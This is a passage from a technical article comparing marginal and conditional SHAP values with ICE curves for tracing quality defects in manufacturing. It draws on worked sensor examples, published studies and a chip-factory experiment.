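| **Marginal contribution** (game theory) | What a player adds by joining a coalition, $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$ |
| **Marginal distribution** (probability) | How often each value of an input occurs, whatever the other inputs are |
| **Conditional distribution** (probability) | How often each value occurs among products with particular values of other inputs |
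| **Marginal effect** | An input's effect averaged over the other inputs, as in a partial dependence plot |
| **Conditional effect** | An input's effect with the other inputs held fixed, as in an ICE curve |

Every SHAP value, whether marginal or conditional, is an average of marginal contributions. The terms "marginal" and "conditional" refer to the distribution that supplies the absent inputs. An ICE curve shows a conditional effect but uses no conditional distribution, so it is closer to marginal SHAP than to conditional SHAP.

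### Two ways to fill in an absent input

The two versions use the same Shapley formula with different value functions:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Suppose a product had a hot melt and the coalition $S$ contains only melt temperature. To get the marginal value, SHAP replaces every background product's melt temperature with the hot one and averages the predictions. Many of the altered products combine a hot melt with the short cooling times that operators use for cooler melts. To get the conditional value, SHAP averages the predictions only for products that actually had a melt this hot, most of which had long cooling times.

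Marginal attribution is also commonly called interventional or off-manifold attribution, and conditional attribution is called observational or on-manifold. The manifold is the region of realistic input combinations.

Marginal attribution preserves the links among the absent inputs in a hybrid, because they all come from the same background product. Some software draws each absent input separately, which can give a different result. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with two inputs that are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Multiplying the two inputs gives an average of 0.5 in the real data, but 0.25 if each input is drawn separately.

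### Credit for a sensor the model does not use

A model with two sensors is enough to show how the versions differ. Let $x_1$ be the melt temperature and $x_2$ the temperature of the barrel wall, each with a normal distribution, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is $r$. The model uses only the first sensor:

$$f(x) = x_1$$

If only the second reading is known, the expected value of the first is $r x_2$. The value functions are therefore:

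| Inputs kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 |
| **First sensor** | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| **Second sensor** | 0 | $r x_2$ |
| **Both** | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Averaging over the two orders of joining, marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ to the first sensor and 0 to the second. Conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{x_1 + (x_1 - r x_2)}{2} = x_1 - \frac{r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{r x_2 + 0}{2} = \frac{r x_2}{2}$$

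If both readings are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, conditional SHAP gives the first sensor 0.6 and the second 0.4. The ICE effect of the first sensor is 1, and the ICE curve for the second is flat. The two methods disagree even though the model has no interactions and both measure from the average.

The unused sensor can rank first. With a correlation of 0.8, if the first reading is 0.5 and the second is 1, conditional SHAP gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The unused sensor ranks first whenever $x_1$ has the same sign as $r x_2$ but is smaller in size, which at this correlation is true of about 30% of products. An engineer would then start with the barrel wall, although changing that reading would not change the prediction.

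Conditional SHAP's shares also depend on which sensors are on the list. If $k$ sensors always show the same value as one another, conditional SHAP gives each $1/k$ of the deviation, even if the model uses only one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in a linear model of five-year mortality fitted to data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When the researchers added body-mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and gave the four real inputs less, while marginal SHAP gave it zero.

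### Changing an input or not knowing it

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but simplified the calculation by assuming independent inputs, which produces the marginal version. Later researchers disagreed about whether the mistake was in the simplification or in the definition.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) wanted to improve the simplification in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They treat an absent input as one whose value we don't know, and $v(S)$ should be the best guess of the prediction from the inputs we do know. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. An engineer who knows only that the barrel wall was hot can infer that the melt was probably hot too, so the best guess of the prediction is above average.

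*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that the definition was wrong and the simplification had accidentally corrected it. The paper treats an absent input as one whose value we change, and it distinguishes the real quantity, such as the temperature of the barrel wall, from the number fed into the model. Heating the real barrel also heats the melt, but changing one number in the software leaves the others as they were. The marginal value function measures the effect of changing the number, so an input that the model doesn't use always gets zero.

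Both groups tested their versions on linear models with correlated inputs and came to opposite conclusions, but each measured accuracy against its own definition. Aas and colleagues used three normally distributed inputs and took the exact conditional SHAP values as the truth. They found that marginal SHAP was less accurate than all of their conditional estimates once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues used simulated data and smartphone sensor recordings, and took the truth to be each input's slope times its distance from the average, which is the marginal SHAP value. They found that marginal SHAP was more accurate than conditional SHAP. These tests show how well each calculation matches the chosen definition, but they can't show which definition is better.

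Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, gave two further arguments for conditional attribution. They first showed that marginal SHAP can explain two models differently even if they make almost the same predictions on real data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. Marginal SHAP, averaged over the data, gave sex a value of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly.

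Frye and colleagues see the zero as a failure to detect a hidden dependence, since other inputs can stand in for sex. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, that a nonzero conditional SHAP value could convince an auditor that a model uses an input when it doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether using a stand-in counts as using the input itself.

The second argument is closer to fault diagnosis. Frye and colleagues simulated records with 20 inputs, each a noisy measurement of the same state, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five inputs showed the opposite state from the rest. An algorithm detected all of these outliers, and a correct explanation would give those five inputs the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed to do this far more often than conditional SHAP did. It failed for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for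 two thirds when there was more.

Marginal SHAP did badly because it mixed records of the two states. Even when it had replaced all five faulty readings, many of the hybrid records looked like outliers. A factory might have the same problem if a fault makes the readings from one group of sensors inconsistent with those from another. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their simulated data, so their conditional SHAP values had no error from estimating it. An engineer would have to estimate the distribution from production records.

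Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question, because marginal attribution is "true to the model" and conditional attribution is "true to the data". They illustrate this with two tests.

In the first, a model predicted whether people would default on a loan. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because the model was linear on the scale they used. An input's marginal SHAP value was therefore exactly the change from setting that input to its average, and no other ranking could have lowered the risk faster. The test still confirms that marginal SHAP is the right version for someone who wants to change the model's prediction.

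The second test used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it gave some credit to genes the model had dropped.

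A sensor the model doesn't use can therefore still be worth investigating. Suppose the real problem is the melt temperature, but the model dropped that input because the barrel temperature gave almost the same information. ICE and marginal SHAP will both show zero effect for melt temperature, while conditional SHAP will give it part of the credit. But conditional SHAP would give the same credit to a sensor that merely changed along with the real cause, because we can't tell from a correlation which quantity influenced the other.

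Chen and colleagues also found a simpler way to account for the dropped genes. They fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, and used ordinary marginal SHAP. This worked about as well as conditional SHAP on the Lasso model, but took seconds instead of six hours.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that both marginal and conditional attributions are meaningful when they fit the question. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any study with SHAP values name the version it used.

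Choosing the right version may not lead to better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations made them more confident. The participants decided whether cases were risky, which is a different task from finding the cause of a defect. Still, an engineer's confidence in a SHAP chart is poor evidence that the chart uses the right version.

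### Predictions for parts nobody has made

ICE and marginal SHAP both run the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Suppose both temperature sensors read 1.5 for a product, and their correlation is 0.8. The ICE curve for the second sensor might extend down to −1.5 while the first stays at 1.5. Among real products with a second reading of −1.5, the first averages −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A first reading of 1.5 is 4.5 standard deviations above that average, and about three in a million of these products would have a first reading that high.

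This is harmless if the model is exactly $f(x) = x_1$. But a fitted model has almost no training examples in that region, so its predictions there are extrapolations that depend mostly on the learning algorithm.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained a random forest on 200 simulated observations in which the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but a second input, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Among these observations, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, as they should. Where one input was high and the other low, there were few observations, and the predictions also depended on $x_2$.

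In a corner with no observations, a tree bases its prediction on observations from elsewhere, which may have a high $x_1$ or a low one. Different trees use different observations, so the forest's average in the corner mixes predictions for high and low $x_1$. An ICE curve for $x_2$ that enters such a corner will therefore slope, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

Hooker and Mentch also simulated 2,000 observations of ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one input's values reduces a model's accuracy. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with the same true effect, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. The neural networks' ICE curves also differed greatly from the true relationship. Linear models had neither problem,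 because they extrapolate in a straight line and the true relationship was linear.

ICE spread is especially vulnerable to extrapolation because it uses the whole curve, including the ends. Reading the curve only at the part's own value and at the target value avoids most of this extrapolation, but the target value may still be unrealistic given the part's other inputs.

Extrapolation can also make ICE disagree with marginal SHAP. When both measure from the same background average, any difference between them comes entirely from interactions in the model. A forest in which $x_2$ matters only in the empty corners has such an interaction, even if the real process has none. An engineer might then look for a physical cause of the interaction when it comes from a lack of data.

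Some hybrids are impossible, not just rare. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a 35-year-old whose loan application was rejected. The model's inputs included age and life stage, which depends entirely on age. Marginal SHAP ranked life stage first, partly because it ran the model on 35-year-olds in the "older" group. When Lee and colleagues allowed only valid combinations, life stage got an attribution of zero and age ranked first. Production data also have inputs that depend on each other. If a model uses both cooling time and total cycle time, marginal SHAP can create a part that cooled for longer than its whole cycle lasted.

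To limit extrapolation, Hooker and Mentch suggest refitting the model without the input in question, or shuffling its values only among similar observations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation, including a restricted form of accumulated local effects, which are curves built up from small changes to an input. These remedies mostly measure an input's importance over a whole data set, so they don't directly explain a single faulty part.

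### A planned experiment and an ordinary production line

The choice between marginal and conditional attribution can explain little of the disagreement that Muaz and colleagues found in their moulding experiment. Their settings were uncorrelated, though not fully independent. If we fix some of the settings at any values, each of the others still averages its middle value. So marginal and conditional SHAP give exactly the same answer over the whole design when effects are straight-line and don't interact. Curved effects and interactions could still cause some difference.

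Extrapolation occurred in the experiment, mainly in the ICE curves. An ICE curve for one of the 64 cube points, where every setting was low or high, varies one setting over the five values in the design. The machine ran the combinations at the low and high values. The middle value lies halfway between them, so the prediction there is an interpolation. Only the lowest and highest values require extrapolation.

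Marginal SHAP extrapolated less for the same parts, because a hybrid of two cube points is also a cube point. If the background data contained the 77 combinations equally often, at least 83% of the hybrids for these parts were combinations that the machine had run. For the star points, which have one setting at an extreme, both methods relied heavily on combinations that the machine had never run.

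Correlations are hard to avoid in ordinary production data. Operators change several settings together when they switch to a new material. A warm day can raise the temperature of the mould, the cooling water and the plastic. Many models also use pressures and temperatures that the machine records during each cycle, and these depend on the settings. When a model includes these measurements, marginal and conditional SHAP are likely to differ, and both ICE and marginal SHAP are likely to use some unrealistic combinations of inputs.

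### Estimating the conditional version

Conditional attribution avoids unrealistic combinations, but its value function is hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the predictions for background products that match the part exactly on the inputs in $S$. With continuous measurements, the only match may be the part itself. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the first input to join $S$ then gets the whole deviation and the others get none. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every input the same share, regardless of the model.

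They saw related problems in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten available inputs. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the seven unused inputs. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs got the same value.

Aas and colleagues developed several estimates that don't need exact matches:

- The Gaussian method assumes that the inputs have a joint normal distribution and calculates the conditional distribution from their averages and correlations.
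- The copula method keeps the observed distribution of each input and uses the normal distribution only to describe how the inputs depend on each other.
- The empirical method gives more weight to background products that are similar to the part on the inputs in $S$.

The empirical method worked well for coalitions of only a few inputs, but the other two were better for larger coalitions. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried combining them, using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that any error in the estimated distribution carries over to the SHAP values.

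*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for this uncertainty. In simulations with 500 observations of five independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. However, if the assumed type of dependence is wrong, the intervals centre on the wrong value. They also apply to an input's importance over a whole data set, so they don't measure the uncertainty of a SHAP value for one faulty part.

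### What the software computes by default

Readers can't tell from the label "SHAP value" on a chart which version the software used. The main options are in two packages, shap for Python and shapr for R. Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, use marginal attribution by default. Sarpong and Commey say the same of KernelSHAP, which works with any model. Aas and colleagues created shapr for conditional attribution, and it now offers a wide range of conditional estimates.

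| Software option | How it fills in absent inputs |
|---|---|
| **KernelSHAP, default** | Marginal |
| **TreeSHAP, interventional (recent default)** | Marginal |
| **TreeSHAP, path-dependent** | From the training data that followed each branch of a tree |
| **shapr** | Conditional, with a choice of estimates |

The path-dependent option of TreeSHAP takes some account of how the inputs vary together, so it is easy to mistake for conditional attribution. Frye and colleagues compared it with marginal and conditional SHAP on survey data about drug use, where ten yes-or-no inputs made the conditional values easy to calculate. Its results were closer to marginal SHAP. It also gave more credit to the most predictive input, which trees tend to split on first.

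The interventional option needs background data, whereas the path-dependent option can use information already stored in the trees. An engineer who ran TreeSHAP without supplying background data should therefore check which option the software used before comparing the results with ICE.

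## Does either method find the root cause in the process itself?

SHAP and ICE analyze a model, so neither can trace a fault to a worn machine part or damp plastic if the model's inputs don't include it. How much they can find depends on what an engineer means by "root cause".

Suppose a heater relay sticks on a moulding machine, so the melt reaches 250 °C instead of 240 °C and the part comes out 0.10 g too light. Melt temperature is the input that departed from its reference value. Either a cooler melt or a longer packing time would restore the weight. The deviation began at the relay, which is not one of the model's inputs.

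| Meaning of "root cause" | Answer for this part | Can SHAP find it? | Can ICE find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Departure:** the input that left its reference value | Melt temperature | Yes, with an on-target product as the background | Yes, by comparing the curve at the part's value and at the target |
| **Repair:** a single change that restores the product | Cooler melt or longer packing | Only in special cases | Yes, where a curve crosses the target weight |
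| **Origin:** the place where the deviation began | The relay | No | No |

Each "yes" applies to the model's prediction and carries over to the machine only if the model describes the machine correctly.

Muaz and colleagues used departure as their standard when they judged SHAP right and ICE wrong. They also accepted that adjusting the packing time would work as a repair. Some of the conflict they found is therefore between two meanings of "root cause". But ICE spread isn't a reliable guide to repairs either, because a curve can vary a lot without ever reaching the target weight.

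### Can a SHAP value guide a repair?

To choose a repair, an engineer needs to know how the prediction responds when an input changes. A SHAP value may not show this. For example, if a model's only input is packing pressure, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. If two such models both predict +0.05 g for a part and average zero over the background data, both give a SHAP value of +0.05 g, even if raising the part's packing pressure slightly would increase one prediction and decrease the other.

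Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers every method with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- **Completeness:** the values for one product sum to its prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Linearity:** if the model has no interactions, an input's value depends only on that input's own term.

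Suppose an engineer has a rule that uses a product's SHAP values to decide whether the prediction rises or falls as one input increases. By the theorem, if the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models with probability $p$, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones with probability above $1 - p$. Someone who ignored the SHAP values and guessed at random could do equally well. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as a flat curve and a steep one.

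The theorem needs two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with some of the background data outside the range of changes the engineer cares about. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to take any shape near the product and bend freely elsewhere. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the product, then changes its predictions farther away until the SHAP value equals any chosen number. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. A random forest's predictions change in steps, so it doesn't meet the condition as stated, although a similar construction should work with steps.

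This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't mean that SHAP is misleading for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. But they also tested a very simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the background data, the sign of the SHAP value at $x = 1$ disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

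They then trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. For each input, they used SHAP to judge whether raising or lowering it would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tables.

The team computed the correct answers for this test by making 20 copies of each example, varying one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and running the model on every copy. The resulting predictions form a short section of an ICE curve, so ICE would have passed the test by construction.

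Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs when the question is how a prediction responds to a change. They give a formula for the chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to an input after $n$ runs at random values:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the range searched, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the output that matters, and $L$ is a limit on the model's slope. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. Searching for joint changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs.

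In SHAP's defense, engineers often want to know the effect of returning a setting to its target, which may be a large change. If the target product is the only background product, the theorem's assumption about the background no longer holds for that change. SHAP then gives the exact predicted effect of resetting a setting when only that setting is off target, but it can still suggest the wrong repair when several are off.

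The theorem concerns a decision based on one product's SHAP values. Engineers can also look at the values for many products, which gives them more information but can still mislead, as it did with age in the heart-disease model of Günther and colleagues.

ICE loses its advantage if an engineer reduces the curve to one number. In a model with a single input, the ICE effect (the prediction minus the curve's average) equals the SHAP value, so it gives no more information about the slope than SHAP does.

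### Parts that the model gets wrong

An engineer is holding a real part, and its weight may differ from the prediction. If $y$ is the measured weight, its distance from the average prediction has two pieces:

$$y - E[f(X)] = \bigl[y - f(x)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x) - E[f(X)]\bigr]$$

SHAP divides up only the deviation that the model predicts. Suppose all the recorded settings are on target, but a faulty temperature sensor reads ten degrees low. The model predicts a normal part and every SHAP value measured from the target is zero, even though the actual part is 0.10 g too light.

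*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls methods such as SHAP "deviation-agnostic" because they explain the prediction $f(x)$ and not its deviation from the measured value. Explaining $f(x) - y$ instead doesn't change any input's contribution, because the measured weight $y$ is fixed and subtracting it lowers the value of every coalition of inputs by the same amount.

Their alternative is likelihood compensation, which *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation (2022)* introduced. The method finds the correction to the inputs that would make the measured result most likely under the model. An input's score is the size of its correction, in the input's own units. Idé and Abe developed the method for cases such as a building's energy use, where the owner may not have the training data or access to the model's internals.

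For a single input, an engineer can do this with an ICE curve by starting at the measured weight and looking for the input value at which the curve reaches it. If each additional degree of melt temperature lowers the weight by 0.01 g, the curve reaches −0.10 g at 250 °C, so the correction is +10 °C, which matches the sensor's error.

But if each tenth of a second of packing adds 0.02 g, a packing time half a second shorter would explain the weight equally well, as would many combinations of the two. The engineer has to check which reading is wrong. The real cause may also be a bad batch of plastic. Likelihood compensation would then still propose correcting a setting, even though every setting was right.

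### When does a curve describe the machine?

Even an accurate model can give a misleading curve. Suppose operators lengthen the packing time whenever a batch of plastic flows badly, and badly flowing plastic makes lighter parts. If nobody records the batch, the model may learn to associate long packing with light parts. Its ICE curve for packing time could slope downwards, and SHAP could attribute a low weight to long packing, although packing longer adds weight on the real machine.

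Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out when this can't happen. They noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl derived in 1993 for estimating causal effects from ordinary data:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = z)] = E_{X_{-j}}\Bigl[E\left(Y \mid X_j = z,\, X_{-j}\right)\Bigr]$$

The left side is the average quality $Y$ if someone sets input $j$ to $z$ on the real machine. The right side is the partial dependence, provided the model correctly predicts the average quality for each combination of inputs. Pearl's formula holds if the other inputs meet the back-door criterion:

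1. None of them is an effect of input $j$.
2. Together they block every path through which a common cause could link input $j$ to the quality.

The unrecorded batch violates the second condition. Adding inputs usually helps, but if two causes affect the same input, including that input in the model can create a false link between them.

Readings taken during the cycle often violate the first condition. Packing pressure changes the pressure inside the mould, which changes the weight. If the model includes both pressures, the ICE curve for packing pressure holds mould pressure fixed and leaves out the effect that passes through mould pressure.

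In Zhao and Hastie's analysis of Boston house prices, prices were higher further from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves of a random forest fell with distance. Being further away seems to lower a house's price directly, mostly near the centres, but more distant houses also tend to have other qualities that raise the price, perhaps less crime. The ICE curves held those qualities fixed.

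*Causal Dependence Plots (2023)* proves that partial dependence shows an input's direct effect on the model's output. To get the total effect, an analyst also needs a causal model of how the other inputs would respond to a change in that input.

The model's accuracy matters as well. Zhao and Hastie fitted three algorithms to data on the fuel economy of cars. Depending on the algorithm, the resulting curves showed slower acceleration either raising or lowering fuel economy. They advise treating such curves as hypotheses, not as a substitute for a randomised experiment.

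A designed experiment helps meet both conditions. The experimenter chooses each setting, so an unrecorded batch of plastic can't influence the choice, and a random running order stops slow changes in the machine from lining up with any one setting. If the model's only inputs are settings, none of them is an effect of another. For SHAP, $v(S)$ then estimates the average quality after someone fixes the settings in $S$ on the real machine.

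The moulding study met most of these requirements, although Muaz and colleagues grouped the runs by temperature. The causal interpretation still holds only for combinations of settings where the model is accurate, which excludes many of those between and beyond the 77 they ran.

An ICE curve also describes the average part with the given settings, since two parts with identical settings can still differ in weight. If unrecorded influences simply add to the weight, changing a setting has the same effect on every part with those settings. Otherwise, the curve may be wrong for the part the engineer is investigating.

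### From humid air to a heavy part

SHAP and ICE can differ about where a quality problem starts. For example, humid air makes the plastic pellets damp, and damp pellets change the part's weight, but the model predicts the weight from moisture alone.

In this invented example, humidity $H$ and moisture $M$ are in standard deviations from their averages, and

$$M = 0.8H + D, \qquad f = M$$

where $D$ is whatever else affects moisture, such as a weak dryer, and the prediction is in hundredths of a gram. On the day of the faulty part, humidity was 1.5 and moisture was 2. Humidity therefore accounts for 1.2 of the moisture, and the dryer or something else accounts for 0.8.

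| Method | Humidity | Moisture |
|---|---|---|
| **ICE effect** | 0 | 2 |
| **Marginal SHAP** | 0 | 2 |
| **Conditional SHAP** | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Causal Shapley, all orders** | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Causal Shapley, causes before effects** | 1.2 | 0.8 |

As with the two temperature sensors, only conditional SHAP among the first three methods credits the input that the model doesn't use.

Causal Shapley values need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. When humidity joins a coalition, the method computes what the moisture would be if someone set the humidity to 1.5. This gives the same numbers as conditional SHAP here, because nothing else in the chain affects humidity. The asymmetric version, in the last row, adds each input only after its causes. It gives humidity the full 1.2 and moisture the 0.8 that arose at the dryer.

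Conditional SHAP matches the causal version here only because humidity comes first in the chain. If humidity were replaced by a sensor reading of water vapour escaping from the mould, and moisture caused that vapour, conditional SHAP would still give the vapour 0.6 and moisture 1.4, assuming the same correlation and the same reading of 1.5. The causal version with all orders would give the vapour 0 and moisture 2, because adding vapour at the mould wouldn't make the pellets damper. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this error in conditional SHAP causal reversal in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*.

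*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several senses in which an input can be irrelevant, and humidity and vapour differ in only one of them. Both are irrelevant to the model's function. Both are informative about the weight on their own, but neither adds information once the moisture is known. The difference is causal, because changing the humidity would change the weight and changing the vapour wouldn't. No calculation on the model or the correlations can distinguish them without some knowledge of the process.

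The best place for a repair may also not be the origin. Controlling the humidity would remove 1.2 of the deviation of 2, whereas drying the pellets properly would remove all of it. The ICE curve for moisture gives the right number for choosing between these repairs.

Without moisture as an input, the model would learn $f = 0.8H$ from humidity alone, and both ICE and SHAP would give humidity 1.2, its total effect. The remaining 0.8 would be the difference between the measured weight and the prediction.

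### Methods that start from a causal graph

In *Causal Structure-Based Root Cause Analysis of Outliers*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2022) look directly for the origin of an outlier. They write each quantity in the causal graph as a function of its direct causes and its own disturbance. To measure a disturbance's effect, they replace it with random draws from its usual distribution and recalculate everything downstream. Their score for how unusual the outcome is equals the negative logarithm of the probability of a result at least that extreme, and they use the Shapley formula to divide this score among the disturbances.

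Suppose the heavy part in the humidity example weighed 2.5 hundredths of a gram too much, 0.5 more than predicted. If we divide the deviation itself, which is simpler than dividing the score, humidity accounts for 1.2 hundredths, moisture's own disturbance for 0.8, and the weight's own disturbance for 0.5. SHAP leaves out this last part, which would give an engineer reason to look for a cause between the dryer and the scales that no sensor recorded.

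However, the method needs more than a graph. Sun and colleagues point out that a graph and ordinary data generally don't determine the disturbances. In the example they are easy to calculate because each one is added on, but this may not be true of a real process.

Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which needs only the graph and the data. It treats the graph's arrows as the players, so humidity could get separate credit for its direct effect on the prediction and its effect through moisture. They designed it partly to fix a flaw in the asymmetric version, which requires causes to join before their effects. Under that rule, humidity never gets a share of its interaction with moisture, because the interaction appears only when moisture joins. They prove that DAG-SHAP is the only method that satisfies four conditions they consider essential. An engineer who rejects one of the conditions,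 or draws an arrow the wrong way, can't rely on that proof.

Factories rarely have a complete causal graph, so some methods try to learn one from production records. *Ensemble Bayesian Network for root cause analysis of product defects* (Wang, Liu and Lu, 2024) does this with data from the plastics industry. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each quantity's probability depends on the quantities with arrows into it. The paper's network links features of a production job, such as the operator, equipment and cycle time, to recorded causes and to whether the job had a quality problem.

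The method has three steps:

1. Split the records by product, since different products may fail for different reasons.
2. Draw repeated samples of each product's records, learn a network from every sample with several algorithms, and merge the networks from each algorithm into one.
3. For a new faulty job, combine the merged networks' answers in a weighted average, which gives a probability for each possible cause.

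Wang and colleagues argue that these probabilities are more useful than the single label an ordinary classifier gives. They cite an earlier test on a chemical process in which a linear classifier had an error rate of 38%, which fell to 17% when another algorithm selected its inputs. They report that their own networks performed well on the plastics data.

Good performance here means agreement with the causes in the records. If staff usually wrote down "packing time" because that was what they adjusted, the network would learn to repeat it. It also can't identify a cause that nobody has recorded. Data alone often can't determine the direction of the arrows, because a chain from humidity through moisture to weight implies the same pattern of correlations as the reverse chain. Engineers can rule out many wrong directions because they know the order of the production steps.

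### A field experiment in a chip factory

The best evidence that SHAP can lead to a real cause comes from the semiconductor maker Hitachi ABB. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes an effort to raise the yield (the proportion of chips that pass the final test) of a transistor chip. The data covered 1,197 batches, with 3,614 measurements from 200 production steps. To protect confidential figures, the company rescaled the yields so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1.

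The team fitted boosted trees to 957 of the batches and used SHAP in two stages. They first added up the mean absolute SHAP values of all the measurements from each production step. An implantation step scored highest at 4.18, followed by an etching step at 2.30, and 159 of the 200 steps scored below 0.1.

Nobody could adjust the measurements from those two steps directly, but several machines could perform each step. The team therefore averaged each step's SHAP values over the batches each machine had processed. For implantation, one machine averaged +2.40 and the other two averaged −13.40 and −11.42. For etching, the averages ranged from +1.57 to −13.48.

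These differences could still have come from something else that varied between batches, so the company ran an experiment. It took 24 wafers from one new batch and divided them into four groups of six, or 372 chips per group. Each group went through either the best or the worst machine at each of the two steps, and all other conditions were the same.

| Rescaled yield | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
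|---|---|---|
| **Worst implantation machine** | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| **Best implantation machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines raised the yield by 47.8 points, and nearly all of that came from the etching machine. With the best etching machine in place, the better implantation machine added only 0.3 points, or about one chip in 372.

The table has the same form as a model with two inputs, so SHAP and ICE can be calculated from the measured yields. Here, the product to explain is the group with both worst machines, and the background is the group with both best machines.

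| | Implantation machine | Etching machine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAP** | −6.35 | −41.45 | −47.8 |
| **ICE effect** | −12.4 | −47.5 | −59.9 |

Both methods put etching well ahead, although the SHAP ranking over all batches had put implantation first. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the worst implantation machines more often than the worst etching machines, which raised implantation's average importance.

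They also suggest that the two improvements together gain less than the sum of their separate gains because a damaged chip can't be restored. But if each machine ruined some chips independently, and a chip could only be ruined once, a better implantation machine should help at least as much when the etching is good as when it is bad, and it helped much less. Either the two faults make each other worse or the wafers varied by chance, and six wafers per group are too few to tell which.

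The paper's headline result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss. This compares the group that had both best machines with the average of the historical batches, many of which had already used good machines. The company calculated it from the confidential yields, but the rescaled yields give nearly the same result. If the best historical batch had no failed chips, the loss fell from 17.9 to 14.0 points, or 21.8%. The control group's loss was 61.8 points, so the reduction relative to that group would be 77%.

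The comparison within the batch is the stronger evidence that the machines caused the losses, because the four groups shared everything else. The 21.7% better indicates what the factory could gain by changing its routine, provided this batch was otherwise typical. After Hitachi ABB later applied the method to a different chip, that chip's yield loss fell by 51.3%. Other changes in the factory may have contributed, because this figure compares production before and after the change without a control group.

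The experiment tested the choice of machines and didn't compare SHAP with ICE. A linear model fitted to the same data gave every measurement from the etching step a weight of zero, which is some evidence that a simpler analysis would have missed that step. But SHAP would have missed a fault that never varied. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. Every product is defective, and the records contain no better temperature to compare with.

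SHAP led the team to two production steps and then to particular machines, but the company's experts proposed what had gone wrong in those machines. They thought the worst implantation machines shed particles onto the wafers, and that the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers in four places.

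## How can an engineer use both without being misled?

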